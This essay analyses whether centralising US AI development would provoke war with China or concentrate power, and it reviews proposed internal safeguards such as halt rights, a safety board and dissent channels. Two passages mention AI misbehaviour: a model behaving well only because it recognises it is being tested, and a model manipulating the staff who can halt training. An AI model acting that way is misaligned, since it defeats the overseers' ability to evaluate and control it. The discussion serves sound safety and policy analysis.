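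Nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence that let one of them prevent retaliation would leave the others defenceless, so they would have to act before it was finished. They might try to steal the research or sabotage the project. If that failed, they might attack its data centres with conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and gamble that the war would stay limited.

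If spies can get into the project, rivals can keep up and the lead disappears. But keeping spies out takes away rivals' easiest way of keeping up and gives them more reason to attack, so better confinement could make the project more provocative even if its designers care only about safety.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid a serious risk of war, and reject all three. The first is that its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The second is that it hides its progress, but the project would need too many people, chips and power stations to stay secret. The third is that its rivals expect to win, but they would expect that only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

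The claim about unaware rivals is hasty. Washington might start early because it expects Beijing to understand the danger later, or because it wants a safer place to do the research. But a Chinese official could not see Washington's motive from outside, and the project itself might convince China that superintelligence matters.

China's response would depend on what it thinks the technology can achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that could subdue a rival without affecting its nuclear deterrent from AI that could remove the deterrent too. A government that expected the first kind would be alarmed but could still defend itself, so it would have less reason to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could keep rough parity if AI improved military power only gradually. Their argument that a project could lead to war is strong only if rivals expect a sudden and overwhelming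 leap.

In one war game about a race to superintelligence, the countries that were behind regularly ended up going to war. Players in a game risk much less than governments do, so this is weak evidence. The early nuclear age suggests that a faster arms race is more likely than a war. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 (Katzke and Futerman, 2025, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*). Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union bombed the other's weapons plants. The Soviet Union built its own bomb, and an arms race followed. However, early atomic bombs, unlike superintelligence, did not threaten to make one country permanently invulnerable.

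Governments also misjudge their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Western commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares plunged, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends. A government that believes it is in a close race may take risks even if there is no race.

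Katzke and Futerman still think states can avoid racing, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, so even a very suspicious state should hold back.

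That result depends on the state placing little value on winning alone. If its leaders wanted dominance and valued it at more than 10, they would race whatever the rival did. American statements give China some reason to suspect such a motive. In 2024 Amodei called on democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority".

Even a state that wants only to survive may decide to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. Building looks safer. Inspections that cut the risk of China building one to 5 percent would make holding back look safer, so inspections could be useful without being perfect.

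Katzke and Futerman thought inspection would be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres. They added that better algorithms could change this, and Anthropic's figures on its 2026 models suggest this is already happening.

Forethought thinks centralising American research would probably intensify the race with China, but says it could be wrong if China has too few chips to respond. Pooling the companies' chips would help an American project get far enough ahead to slow down later, which might reduce the danger. But Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models. China might also pool its companies' chips more efficiently. If politicians had justified the project to the public as a way to beat China, it would also be hard to pause when a pause was most needed. Admitting Chinese inspectors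 from the start would make the project much less provocative than inviting them after it had gained a lead.

### One judgement and one target

A single project would also make its safety judgements without the separate attempts at safety that several companies provide. A flaw it missed could affect every later model, because each generation helps build the next.

The project could recreate some of this variety internally. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research and an audit team that tries to show how the project's methods could fail. This would help if the teams were free to disagree. But they would share a budget, leadership and probably an underlying model, so their mistakes would be more alike than those of separate companies.

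A single project might not have fewer weak points for a thief either. Forethought points out that merging companies leaves fewer security systems to defend, but not necessarily fewer people or buildings. If five companies with 4,000 employees each became one project with 25,000, spies would have more people to bribe. A merger would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before the project had finished its defences. Forethought expects a merger to help more against small states and criminals than against China, which has the resources to exploit a remaining weakness and would have more reason to try.

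Concentrating the project in one place also makes a military attack more effective, because a few missiles could stop all the work. Spreading the project over several sites would reduce that danger, but it would conflict with the SL5 draft's one-building rule and require more guards. An attack could also break the confinement without destroying the model, for example if staff had to rush the weights to a less secure site.

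### Which of these dangers would internal safeguards reduce?

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on expert interviews to propose safeguards in case the US government centralises AI development, but takes no position on whether it should. The safeguards deal best with the danger that one person or team misjudges a model.

Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever effective compute had grown by a certain factor. In 2025 that factor was two in OpenAI's framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. If effective compute grew 16-fold, staff would report four times under OpenAI's rule, twice under Anthropic's and once under Google DeepMind's. They would report each ability well before it reached the level that required a pause, so that leaders had time to prepare.

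Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to report imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run, much as Toyota's production workers can stop the line. They would need only one designated contact to carry out the order. Senior employees would take turns as the contact, and would stay away from the model during their turn so that it could not manipulate them. The person who ordered the halt would have to justify it within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse this power, but a false alarm would usually delay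 training by only about an hour. This rule would fill a gap in the SL5 draft.

A board of civilian technical experts would have the final say on whether to resume. Its approval would also be necessary at these points:

- before the first phase of training
- after that phase
- before internal deployment
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing

Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Doubt would count against going ahead, whereas developers in a race usually have an incentive to go ahead despite it. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe but would have no say in whether to accept that risk.

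Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project which kept these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A single project removes the domestic rivals who could undercut its rules but not the foreign ones, so a board under pressure to beat China might accept a weaker safety case instead of pausing.

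If AI made the project's own research 30 times faster, a team of ten reviewers might have to grow to 300 or more to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore set a hard limit on the speedup, so that people could still supervise the work.

Staff who disagree with their managers would have a dissent channel modelled on the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to examine and resolve the complaint. The employee would remain anonymous, could speak through a representative, and could appeal. At OpenAI, such a panel could have examined the confidential evidence before the company dismissed anyone.

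Legal protection is less certain. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Both measures would bring more warnings to the project's leaders and inspectors, but the public and other developers would still hear little.

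Hastings-Woodhouse tries to make a mistaken race less likely by separating the office that tracks Chinese progress from the teams building AI, because those teams might exaggerate the threat to justify working faster. That office would also prepare for crises. For example, if the United States paused because of a serious danger, it would tell China, ideally with verifiable evidence, and seek a treaty. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify such a treaty, perhaps with other countries. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods of monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, when their countries were still rivals. These measures could prevent a race based on bad intelligence, but would not reassure a rival that correctly believed the project aimed to get ahead of it.

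These safeguards do least to reduce the danger of concentrated power. Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves the subject out of the report, but lists an attempt by insiders to seize power among the crises to prepare for, and says it might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Soldiers might not be able to intervene if they already depended on the AI the insiders controlled.

The board would offer some protection. On one of the bodies Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model, the president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. If a five-member AI board had the same party limit and required a two-thirds majority for risky steps, four members would have to agree, so one party could not approve such a step alone. But the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it could not stop a president from using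 a safe, obedient model against political opponents.

A president might also remove the people responsible for oversight. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and in June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could pass a law to make such dismissals harder, but courts might not enforce it in time.

Divided control of the weights among countries, as in the draft treaty from Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would be harder for one leader to undo. But a president could still seize a model already running in an American data centre, unless the other countries noticed and could shut it down in time.
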